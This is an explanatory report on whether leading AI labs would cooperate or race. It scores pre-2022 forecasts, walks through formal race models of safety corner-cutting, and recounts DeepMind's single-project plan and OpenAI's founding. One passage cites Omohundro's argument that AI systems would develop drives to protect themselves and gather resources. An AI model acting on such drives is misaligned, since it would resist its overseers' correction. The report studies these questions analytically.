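# Would leading AI developers cooperate or race? Forecasts made before 2022 and how they turned out

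## What was predicted and how to score it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people can. A handful of organisations are trying to build it, and people close to the research have long disagreed about how those organisations would treat one another as they approached that goal. Some expected, or planned for, a small group of safety-minded laboratories that would hold back for each other or pool their work, while others expected rivalry as soon as the technology became valuable. Forecasts from before 2022 are the most informative, because the success of ChatGPT at the end of that year made the competition obvious and easy to predict.

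Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI started in December 2015, in part as a rival to Google. Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronicle of the field, dates an "arms race" among OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google from that release.

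A *leading developer* is an organisation whose best model is at or close to the highest capability of its time. A model is the trained system underneath a product such as ChatGPT. A *race* is a contest in which each developer speeds up because it fears that another will get there first. Two companies that hurry for reasons of their own are not racing, so the evidence has to include some sign of the fear, such as a launch that one company brought forward after a rival's. A *commercial race* is driven by revenue, customers and investors, unlike a race between states or for scientific credit.

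The philosopher Toby Ord used the word "race" more loosely in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024. He described the danger of racing as cutting corners on safety to reach AGI first. That description nearly settles by definition the disputed question of whether competition harms safety work. Ord's dating is more useful. He says OpenAI and DeepMind were already racing around 2020, Anthropic joined later, and in 2023 the contest widened into one between the largest companies on Earth. The forecasts that "the labs will race" and that "big companies will race for customers" therefore became testable at different times.

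### Four claims inside one question

The question "Would they cooperate or race?" combines at least four claims, each of which could be true or false regardless of the others.

1. Few developers would lead. "Few" can mean a single project or half a dozen companies, so the test is the number each author gave or clearly implied.
2. The leaders would hold back for one another, or assist one another. Holding back means delaying or stopping work that a developer could have gone on with. Assisting means giving a rival staff, computing power or unpublished findings. A company can publish safety research while racing flat out, so friendly gestures of that sort do not settle the matter.
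3. Products and revenue would set the pace. If so, release dates and research priorities should follow customers and investors more than scientific curiosity or caution.
4. Competition would shorten safety work. The comparison is with what the same developer would have done without rivals, which nobody can observe directly. A company might hire more safety researchers every year and still give each new model less testing.

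Two companies could lead the field and compete fiercely, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Developers could compete hard for revenue and still lengthen their testing, because customers punish products that fail. A dozen developers could, at least in principle, agree on a pause. Someone who "predicted the race" may therefore have been right that companies would race to sell products but wrong about how many companies would be selling them.

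### What goes into the record

For each statement, the scorer records the author, the date, the kind of statement and, most importantly, the exact claim. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, reported in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that it was hard to learn much from the track record of forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead, partly because so many were too vague to judge. A 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. But a scorer would have to define "reliable" before checking a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. "The labs will cooperate" is also vague, because the scorer would have to define "cooperate".

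Some vague statements can still be scored. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) extracted testable predictions even from the Chinese Room, a philosophical thought experiment about whether a computer program could understand anything. They also warned against reading the claims of people one dislikes too broadly and those of people one admires too narrowly. The scorer should first find the most reasonable version of the statement that evidence could prove wrong, and only then ask whether it was true.

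Researchers have sorted AI predictions into dated outcomes, scenarios, plans, and general statements about the field. A slightly different division works better for predictions about how companies will behave.

| Kind of statement | What the author commits to | What the evidence can test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | This will happen | Whether it happened |
| Conditional warning | If this happens, something bad follows | Whether the bad result followed, provided the condition held |
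| Hope | This would be good and could happen | Whether it was as feasible as the author assumed |
| Strategy | We will do this in order to get that | Whether they did it, and whether it worked |

OpenAI's 2018 Charter shows why forecasts should be kept separate from warnings and strategies. In it, OpenAI warned that the last stretch of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a safety-conscious project with compatible values came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". This promise, the *assist clause*, described OpenAI's own strategy. OpenAI did not forecast that such a project would appear, or that other developers would do the same. According to Euronews (2026), OpenAI had abandoned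 the strategy by April 2026.

### The verdicts

Each statement receives one of four verdicts: right, partly right, wrong or not scoreable. A statement is right if events went substantially as described, and partly right if one part failed or the effect was much weaker or later than stated. It is wrong if events went the other way. It is not scoreable if its wording is too vague to judge, its conditions never arose or its outcome is not yet due. The cut-off is December 2026.

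Armstrong and his co-authors used a similar scale on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who in 1999 had published a list of predictions for 2009. They broke the list into 172 statements, and nine volunteers made 531 assessments. The volunteers marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false, and could not classify 11%. Assessments that Kurzweil had commissioned gave scores of 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. The gap is a strong argument against letting forecasters grade their own predictions, and the 11% shows that some statements will be impossible for any grader to classify.

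Some old predictions are easier to judge against each other than against a fixed standard. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 essay, scores a debate between the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI would surpass human intelligence. The reviewer asked which man's followers would have been more surprised by what came next. Yudkowsky had held that algorithms mattered much more than computing power, and had guessed that a human-level mind could run on a 2008 desktop computer. Progress over the following decade depended on enormous growth in computing power, so on that point Yudkowsky's followers would have been far more surprised than Hanson's. The same test can be applied to two people who disagreed in 2016 about whether laboratories would stand aside for one another.

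Scoring should also account for difficulty because, as Muehlhauser notes, anyone can get many forecasts right by making easy ones. Companies in the same business usually compete, so merely predicting competition deserves little credit. An author who said what would start it, or who would join it, took more of a risk. Confidence is harder to account for because long-range forecasters often stated no odds. Getting half of one's predictions right is respectable for a forecaster who gave each of them even odds, but dismal for one who was 90% sure.

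Whether the author's reason proved correct is a separate judgment, because forecasts can come true by luck and careful forecasters can be wrong. Armstrong and his colleagues thought the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its organisers included some of the best-qualified people alive and had divided the problem sensibly, but they badly underestimated its difficulty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had no background in AI, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade. The distinction matters in practice for forecasts about AGI developers. Someone who expected a race because governments would demand one, and who then saw a race for customers, would have predicted the outcome correctly, but their reasoning would have been a poor guide to what would happen next.

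Forecasts about whether AI developers would cooperate or race are in one respect easier to score than most AI forecasts, because companies leave evidence along the way in their releases, mergers, budgets and promises. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that nobody can have a proven record of predicting when AGI arrives, because it is a single event that had not happened when they wrote.

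### Where scoring goes wrong

Conditional warnings such as "if the labs race, safety will suffer" are hard to falsify. The warning is untested if no race happens, and if one happens and safety work holds up, a defender can reply that the race was not fierce enough. The warning may also change the behaviour it describes. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chipmakers turned into a target because each feared falling behind the others. A warning about a race could likewise frighten developers into making an agreement or moving faster.

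Scoring also has to distinguish claims that something could happen from claims that it would. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems of almost any design would develop drives to protect themselves and gather resources. Armstrong and colleagues found strong support for the claim that this could happen, but much less for the claim that it very likely would. For a warning about competition, the scorer likewise checks whether the condition was met and then whether the consequence followed, and gives credit for foreseeing the condition only if the author said it was likely.

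People tend to remember the forecasters who were right. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, an essay on Yudkowsky's record, argues that newcomers to the field tended to know his successes and not his misses. A famous success is also not good evidence of skill. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) argued that correctly calling an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment, because people who habitually make extreme forecasts will catch the occasional extreme event, while people who weigh the evidence stay nearer the middle and miss it. They examined three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation from the *Wall Street Journal*. The experts known for one bold win were the worst over the long run, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. A partial remedy is to score every relevant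 forecast in a whole document, including the misses. The choice of document can still be selective, though, and many people who held a view in 2015 never wrote it down.

Some plans are known only from accounts that participants gave years later, and people tend to remember their predictions as closer to the outcome than they were. In *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) asked people in Taiwan to predict the vote shares in six mayoral contests in 2014, then to recall those predictions five to ten weeks after the vote. Someone who had predicted 55% for a candidate who then won 65% might remember having predicted 60%. Of the 24 people who completed both sessions, 21 showed this bias on at least one contest, though it affected only 38% of the individual predictions. The sample is small, but these people were looking back only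 weeks and had no reputation at stake, whereas a founder may be looking back ten years and has more to gain from the answer.

We date a statement by when it was written, even if it became public later. An email written in 2015 and released by a court in 2024 counts as a 2015 statement. When someone recalls 2015 in a 2024 interview, we record both dates. The recollection can help establish what a plan was, but we don't credit the speaker with foresight for it.

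### An invented statement, scored

Suppose a researcher wrote this in a blog post in May 2019: "If one lab's chatbot becomes a hit, the others will rush out their own within a year, because investors will demand it, and safety testing will suffer."

The researcher's warning is conditional. It bears on the third and fourth claims, but not on how many developers would lead or whether they would help one another. The condition was met in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. A chatbot would have been an unusual choice of trigger in 2019, when, as Ord recalls, game-playing programs were the leading work on AGI. But the researcher wrote "if" and gave no probability, so they get no credit for foreseeing ChatGPT.

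Microsoft and Google both released chatbots in 2023, well within the year, so the next part of the prediction was right. The reason given for it was partly right. By Ord's account, Microsoft saw a chance to take Google's search business, and Google responded by merging its two AI laboratories and pushing their models into products. Google seems to have been defending an existing business more than obeying investors. But Ord also describes laboratories that depended on corporate partners for computing power, and partners that wanted products quickly in return, which is closer to what the researcher had in mind.

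The prediction that "safety testing will suffer" does not include a measure. A reasonable version would be that competition led developers to spend less time testing each model before release. Evidence could test this, but launch dates alone are not enough, so this part cannot be scored until someone has examined the testing.

Suppose the same researcher tells an interviewer in 2024, "I always said ChatGPT would start a race." That doesn't change the score, because in the 2019 post the researcher made only a conditional prediction and didn't mention how likely the condition was.

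## How rivalry changes safety choices in formal models

In a mathematical model, a researcher can remove a developer's rivals and calculate how its safety choices change. Much of the later work starts from the *race model* in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute.

### The race model

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level.

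A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards the other teams. At e = 0 it doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The value of μ determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Abandoning all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score. That rarely changes the winner when capabilities range from 0 to 10, but it often does when they range from 0 to 2.

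Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices at which no team could do better by changing only its own. They started with the case where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to real AI research, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Since the teams all have the same information, they choose the same safety level s, and each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n.

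Suppose one team then lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ.
- Its AI becomes riskier in the cases where it would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n, which gives

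s = μ/(en)

when μ is below en. When μ is en or more, cutting corners doesn't pay even for a team with full precautions, and s = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

When μ = 2 and enmity e = 1, two teams both take full precautions, since en is 2, and the risk is 0. With five teams, the safety level s falls to 2/5 and the risk rises to 0.60. Extra rivals raise the risk because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous. If the five teams halve their enmity to 0.5, s rises to 2/2.5, or 0.8, and the risk falls to 0.20.

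### What teams know about each other

Now let each team know its own capability x but nobody else's. A strong team will probably win in any case, so it has more to lose from an unsafe AI, while a weak team needs to gamble. The equilibrium safety level is

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

up to a maximum of 1. The overall risk is 1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)μⁿ] otherwise.

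If every capability is public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to drop to s − Δ. It would then expect s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Overtaking pays whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e, or keeps full precautions if the gap is larger than e. When μ is at least e, the overall risk is

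1 − μ/[e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)μⁿ].

With μ = 2, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Two races between two teams, both with e = 1, show why the extra knowledge can do harm. In the first, both teams have the highest possible capability, 2. If each knows only its own capability, it expects to win and takes full precautions. If each also knows the other's, they undercut one another until neither takes any precautions, and disaster is certain. In the second race, the capabilities are 1 and 0. With private information, the stronger team fears a better rival and chooses s = 1/2. With public information, it knows it is well ahead and chooses s = 1. Public information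 therefore reduces the risk in lopsided races but increases it in close ones, and at these settings the harm is larger than the benefit.

The table also shows that halving enmity reduces risk much less when teams know their own strength. The risk for five teams then falls by about a third, compared with two-thirds when they don't know it.

But more information or more rivals can also lower the risk. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 0.5, the risk is 42% with public information and 56% with private. When μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the private-information risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

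Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, questioned the assumption that the highest score always wins. They modelled two states racing for a dangerous military technology and added luck, so that a small lead only improved a state's chances of winning. Public information was then riskier than private information only if a small lead nearly decided the race. Otherwise, a runner-up gained too little from cutting corners, even when it knew it was close. Having no information was still at least as safe as having private information.

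They illustrated the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40, while the Soviets had 4. The 2013 warning about public information depends on the model's assumptions, whereas greater enmity reduced safety in both models.

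### Why companies might underinvest in safety

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, applied the economics of product safety to AI. Companies usually have three outside reasons to make safe products: customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages, and regulators impose penalties. The three researchers argued that each of these reasons was weaker in AI.

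Customers can't tell how safe a complex neural network is, and its developer may not know either. Much of the harm would fall on people who never bought the product. The damages from a large enough disaster would exceed what the company could pay, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make it account for the full danger. Regulators would need to understand a fast-changing technology in detail, and companies could move abroad to avoid regulation.

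Competition adds to the problem by making speed more valuable. If one company spends less on testing, it can expect to gain on its rivals, so they cut their own testing to catch up. All of them end up in roughly the same positions as before, but with more dangerous systems. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues thought the most likely reason they didn't race to the bottom was that regulation, liability and customers had kept safety above a minimum level.

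They used a simple table of payoffs to work out when cooperation would be rational. A company gets a if it and its rival both develop responsibly, and d if both cut corners. It gets b if it is responsible and the rival isn't, and c if it cuts corners while the rival is responsible. If it thinks the rival will cooperate with probability p, it should cooperate when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Each of the five factors that they said would make cooperation easier changes one term:

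- high trust (a higher p)
- shared upside, meaning large gains if both cooperate (a higher a)
- low exposure, meaning a small loss if the rival doesn't reciprocate (a higher b)
- low advantage, meaning little to gain by exploiting a responsible rival (a lower c)
- shared downside, meaning heavy losses if both cut corners (a lower d)

Suppose a company's payoff is 4 if it and its rival both cooperate (a), 0 if only it cooperates (b), 3 if only it cuts corners (c) and 2 if both cut corners (d). The company should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. If a greater danger of joint disaster lowers d to 1, it needs to be only more than half sure. But if c rises to 5, the company does better by cutting corners whatever its rival does. Plans that relied on goodwill between the heads of laboratories could raise a company's confidence that its rival would cooperate (p),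 but they also depended on c staying low, and c rises when the leading companies are close together.

Companies have more reason to cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly, because one that exploits its rival today can expect retaliation tomorrow. Askell and colleagues therefore thought that one-round tables like this one made cooperation look harder than it was. They added that very rapid progress would leave fewer rounds in which to retaliate. They also noted that self-regulation had worked better for American nuclear power plants than for chemical companies, perhaps because a government regulator could penalize the nuclear operators.

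By "cooperate" they meant only that companies would keep investing an acceptable amount in responsible development. Two companies could do that and still compete as hard as they liked on research. Their argument is therefore relevant to whether competition shortens safety work, but much less relevant to whether one developer would stop to help another.

### When a race needs regulation

In the 2013 model, developers earn nothing until the race ends. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds income during the race. Developers need W rounds of work to win a final prize B, and in every round they share revenue b in proportion to their speed. A developer that ignores safety avoids the cost of precautions and works v times as fast. It also risks a setback that wipes out its earnings, with probability p if it never takes precautions. Developers tend to copy whoever is doing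 best, so profitable behaviour spreads.

When the finish is near, the prize per round, B/W, is much larger than b, and the smaller terms hardly matter. Two safe developers then expect B/2W each per round, and two unsafe ones expect (1 − p)vB/2W. Both are better off safe if

p > 1 − 1/v.

That isn't enough to make safe behaviour spread, because a safe developer loses the whole prize when it meets an unsafe one. Safe behaviour has the advantage only if

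p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33, the developers gain from taking the risk. Above 0.78, the fear of a setback keeps them safe without any rules. In between, they would all be better off developing safely but drift towards unsafe development. Han and colleagues found that regulation would help in this middle range. Adding more teams widens the range, because it becomes more likely that at least one of them will skip safety precautions and win.

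When the finish is far away, steady revenue outweighs the prize, so being first matters less. In simulations with a 60% risk of a setback, unsafe developers dominated short races, while safe ones did better in long ones. Han and colleagues concluded that regulators should encourage more risk-taking in some long races where the danger was low. But they measured welfare by the developers' own average payoffs, so the conclusion doesn't apply to a technology that endangers everyone else. How much revenue discourages unsafe development also depends on how customers behave. At v = 1.5, an undetected unsafe developer gets 60% of a round's market when competing with a safe one. If nearly all customers went to the faster company, revenue would reward haste much as the final prize does.

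*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a similar game. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which had a higher immediate payoff but increased their own risk of a setback. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that attitudes to risk would matter. The data supported neither prediction.

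The most reliable predictor of an unsafe move was an unsafe move by the opponent in the previous round. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for an effect of falling behind was weaker, and its statistical significance depended on which other variables were included. These were exploratory findings from 338 people playing a game, a very different setting from a company's boardroom. Still, they resemble the process Armstrong and colleagues imagined, in which each team reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others.

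### Which results are forecasts

Most of these results warn of what could happen if the models' assumptions hold. The race model assumes that the first AI will be extremely powerful and that a careless team could cause a disaster. Nobody measured μ or e for the real industry, so 5/12 was never an estimate of the actual danger. The evidence can only be used to test the direction of the effects, such as whether developers took fewer precautions when a rival caught up.

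Askell and colleagues described their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios "instead of offering predictions", and said it applied only if being first brought at least a moderate advantage. They deserve credit for explaining how competition could reduce safety, but they did not say how likely that was.

*The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018) forecast that the number of competing teams was unlikely ever to be very large, because AGI is so difficult. In its model, every team has to pay for research but only the winner gets the prize, so only the most competitive teams take part. This forecast can be scored against the number of leading developers, but the race model can't, because it takes the number of teams, n, as an input.

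### One winner, one finish line, no revenue

The assumption of a single winner looks doubtful now that several companies sell leading models at the same time. Dropping it doesn't necessarily improve the outlook. Emery-Xu and colleagues considered a race in which the loser's tests could cause a disaster too. Each side then chose less safety, because caution still slowed it down but removed only part of the danger.

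Being first may also be worth less than the race model assumes. Askell and colleagues noted that latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition could lead some firms to release too early to get ahead and others to wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments.

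Companies could also compete indefinitely to stay ahead. Askell and colleagues expected the pressure to continue in such a race as long as the leaders were close. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race of this kind between two firms that earn profits continuously and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

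The outcome depends on λ, a measure of how dangerous it is to race:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no agreement to keep pace with safety research lasts.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint can both last.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last but unconditional racing can't.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, so the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Relative to its initial profit, each firm earns 0.40 if both keep pace with safety research and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer restraint. But a firm with a small lead has no reason to slow down first, because it earns only 0.340 if it slows down for a while and its rival never does.

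This version also reverses the 2013 result about information. Teams in the race model choose once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's strength only to judge how close the contest is. In a continuing race, a firm can also use information about its rival to notice a broken agreement and respond. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress made restraint harder to sustain, because a firm could build a lasting lead before anyone noticed. In the middle range of danger, restraint survived only if rivals saw a new model soon enough.

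A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), shows that openness can also backfire. It models firms that can stop only once, and permanently, and that suspect their rival might never stop. When trust is very low, they race until disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop immediately or never, and faster detection can at first make an early stop less likely, because each firm would rather see the other stop before stopping itself. As a real example of the preference it studies, the paper opens with Hassabis saying in January 2026 that he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

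Revenue during the race can make a firm more or less cautious, because it gives the firm something to lose in a disaster but also rewards it for getting ahead. Revenue does not fund the next stage of development in either the Han model or the Fudenberg and Koh models, so they leave out the pressure on a company that needs this year's customers to pay for next year's computing power.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, found that dividing the same total resources among more firms led the firms to shift from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms kept racing even though they expected to lose, on average, from achieving AGI. This result is bleaker than the 2013 one, in which a team could expect some benefit from winning.

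Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to quantify the effect. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they take 69 months and the chance is about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from another group's scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition to reproduce that pace, so the figures illustrate the mechanism and do not estimate the real danger. A more useful finding is that if one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and most of the benefit of a common rule can be lost.

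A developer with a large enough lead would take precautions even without an agreement with its rivals. In the public-information version of the race model, the leader takes full precautions once its advantage over the runner-up is at least e. Askell and colleagues likewise cited research on endless technology races, which found that the front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed as its lead grows, and that one company tends to become entrenched in the lead.

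## Whether one careful project could keep its lead

A developer with a one-year lead can spend ten months checking its system and still finish first, but a developer with a one-month lead can't. Some people who wanted a careful path to AGI therefore concluded that the best researchers should gather in one place and work on one project, with no close rival to hurry them. Under this *single-project plan*, the project could be a laboratory that pulled ahead of the others or one formed by merging several laboratories.

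A large lead is not enough by itself. The project has to stay ahead while it pauses and its rivals keep working. It also has to spend the pause on safety, and outsiders have to believe that it will. Otherwise, they have a reason to start their own project.

### How long a lead could last

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. His answer depended on how much time separated the first project from the second and on how long the takeoff would last, meaning the time AI would need to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

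If the first project is six months ahead, it would finish a week-long takeoff before the second project began its own, but a twenty-year takeoff would overlap almost entirely with the second project's. With a takeoff of months or a few years, either could happen. Bostrom looked at earlier technology races to gauge the likely gap. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after the Soviet Union.

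Bostrom claimed that a short lead would be decisive if a takeoff lasted days or weeks, but he did not forecast that one careful project would keep its lead. No project had gone through such a fast takeoff by December 2026, so that case remains untested.

Bostrom also recommended that projects collaborate. His case, which counts as a hope in this report's terms, was that collaboration would reduce haste, leave more money and time for safety, spread ideas about how to control a powerful AI, and share the benefits more widely. Among other things, he suggested that companies promise in advance to give away any profits above a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year. This promise could calm people who feared that the winner would keep everything, if they trusted the company to honour it.

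### What Hassabis planned

Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), is the fullest account of someone trying to follow the single-project plan. Mallaby writes that Hassabis assumed the best chance of safe AI was a "singleton", here meaning one safety-minded laboratory that would develop AGI for everybody. Hassabis imagined bringing elite scientists to a secluded research centre, as the Manhattan Project had gathered physicists in New Mexico. He once believed that a single laboratory could take responsibility for safety all the way to AGI, according to Unsupervised Learning's *Unpacking DeepMind's Quest for SuperIntelligence with Demis Hassabis' Biographer*.

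Windows Central reported a more competitive version from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who said Hassabis meant to reach AGI first and then use Google's lead to work on safeguards. Kokotajlo was describing another company's plan, so his version deserves less weight than Mallaby's, which draws on more than 30 hours of interviews with Hassabis.

Hassabis's own descriptions from 2026 put more stress on collaboration. At Davos in January he said it had always been his "dream" that developers would work together scientifically as AGI approached. He wanted an international equivalent of CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva funded by many governments. The world's best minds would take the final steps towards AGI there, and philosophers, economists and social scientists would help decide what the technology was for. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these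 remarks from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

In an interview with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which Versolexis transcribed, he said the careful route might have taken one or two decades longer. He said specialised systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, could still have produced cures and new materials while work on AGI continued slowly.

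These accounts contain at least two different plans. In Kokotajlo's version, DeepMind wins and then slows down, which requires a long lead but no help from rivals. In the CERN version, the leading developers agree to pool their work near the end, so none of them needs a lead. Mallaby has described the CERN idea differently, as an international body that would set rules for AI. Someone could hope for all of these at once, but they would fail for different reasons.

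Most of this evidence is hindsight, and there is less from the time itself. In an interview published in early 2016, Hassabis compared DeepMind to the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project for its ambition and talent, and said it could hire the best scientists from each country every year. So by then he was gathering researchers in one place and thinking of DeepMind as a project of that kind, but the comparison doesn't establish that he expected other projects to stay away or to join his.

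His conduct in 2014 is better evidence. When Google bought DeepMind, he tried to secure an independent safety board with the final say over how the company released its AI, Mallaby told the podcast host Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Since he asked for such a board when selling DeepMind, he plausibly expected it to be the laboratory that mattered.

### Why the project was never single

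DeepMind needed outside money to get ahead, and its backers had their own aims. It raised £2 million at the start, £1.4 million of it from the investor Peter Thiel, according to 1843's *DeepMind and Google*. Thiel had said in 2009 that his greatest fear about the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence transforms the world, was that it would take too long to arrive. Co-founder Demis Hassabis then sold the company to Google, mainly to get computing power that he expected to speed up the work. He told Fortune, in *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), that he knew he was in some ways underselling the company. DeepMind later tried and failed to win independence from Google.

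Google already had an AI group, Google Brain, when it bought DeepMind, and did not merge the two until 2023. By then, Hassabis told Fortune, even Google lacked the computing power for two leading projects. Facebook had offered more for DeepMind than Google did, and had opened its own AI laboratory in December 2013, so at least one very rich company would have been outside the single project whatever anyone else did.

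Hassabis gave Abram a technical reason for the plan's failure. He and his colleagues had expected that mastering language and abstract concepts would take one to three more breakthroughs. Instead, the transformer, a neural-network design that other Google researchers had published in 2017, was enough when combined with some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI made a much larger transformer and released it to the public. Being ahead in ideas was less of an advantage than he had assumed, because the decisive idea was available to anyone who would pay to scale it up.

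### The meeting at SpaceX

The safety board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Musk chaired the meeting, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also took part. Mustafa Suleyman warned that people who lost their jobs to AI would come for its makers with pitchforks. Eric Schmidt of Google replied that new jobs had always replaced old ones.

In December Musk, Hoffman and Thiel were among the backers of OpenAI, a new non-profit laboratory that announced $1 billion in pledges. According to Mallaby, Hassabis thought Musk and Hoffman had accepted an invitation made in good faith, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then used what they heard to double-cross him.

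Emails that became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, complicate that story. On 25 May 2015, three months before the meeting, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI whatever anyone did, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he ran, begin a "Manhattan Project for AI". He hoped to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers and have a non-profit hold the technology for the world. On 24 June he sent a fuller plan, to which Musk replied, "Agree on all." The plan's mission was to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals.

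Musk was thus already helping to plan a rival when he chaired DeepMind's safety board. What he heard at the meeting may have hardened his view, but it didn't give him the idea. Mallaby told Mounk that Musk had by then set up OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Musk did already intend to compete, but OpenAI had not yet been founded.

The emails also show that Altman wanted the best researchers on one project that would get to AGI first and treat safety as a basic requirement. Mallaby says Hassabis wanted something similar, and both men used the same historical comparison, but they disagreed about who should be in charge.

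The result met the strict definition of a race almost immediately. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits. In February 2016 Musk told Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, to pay whatever it took to hire the best people, because otherwise DeepMind would beat them. He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news given its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. This is evidence from the time that people outside DeepMind believed it was aiming for sole control, although it is an opponent's caricature and "one mind" could as easily refer to a single AI as to a single laboratory.

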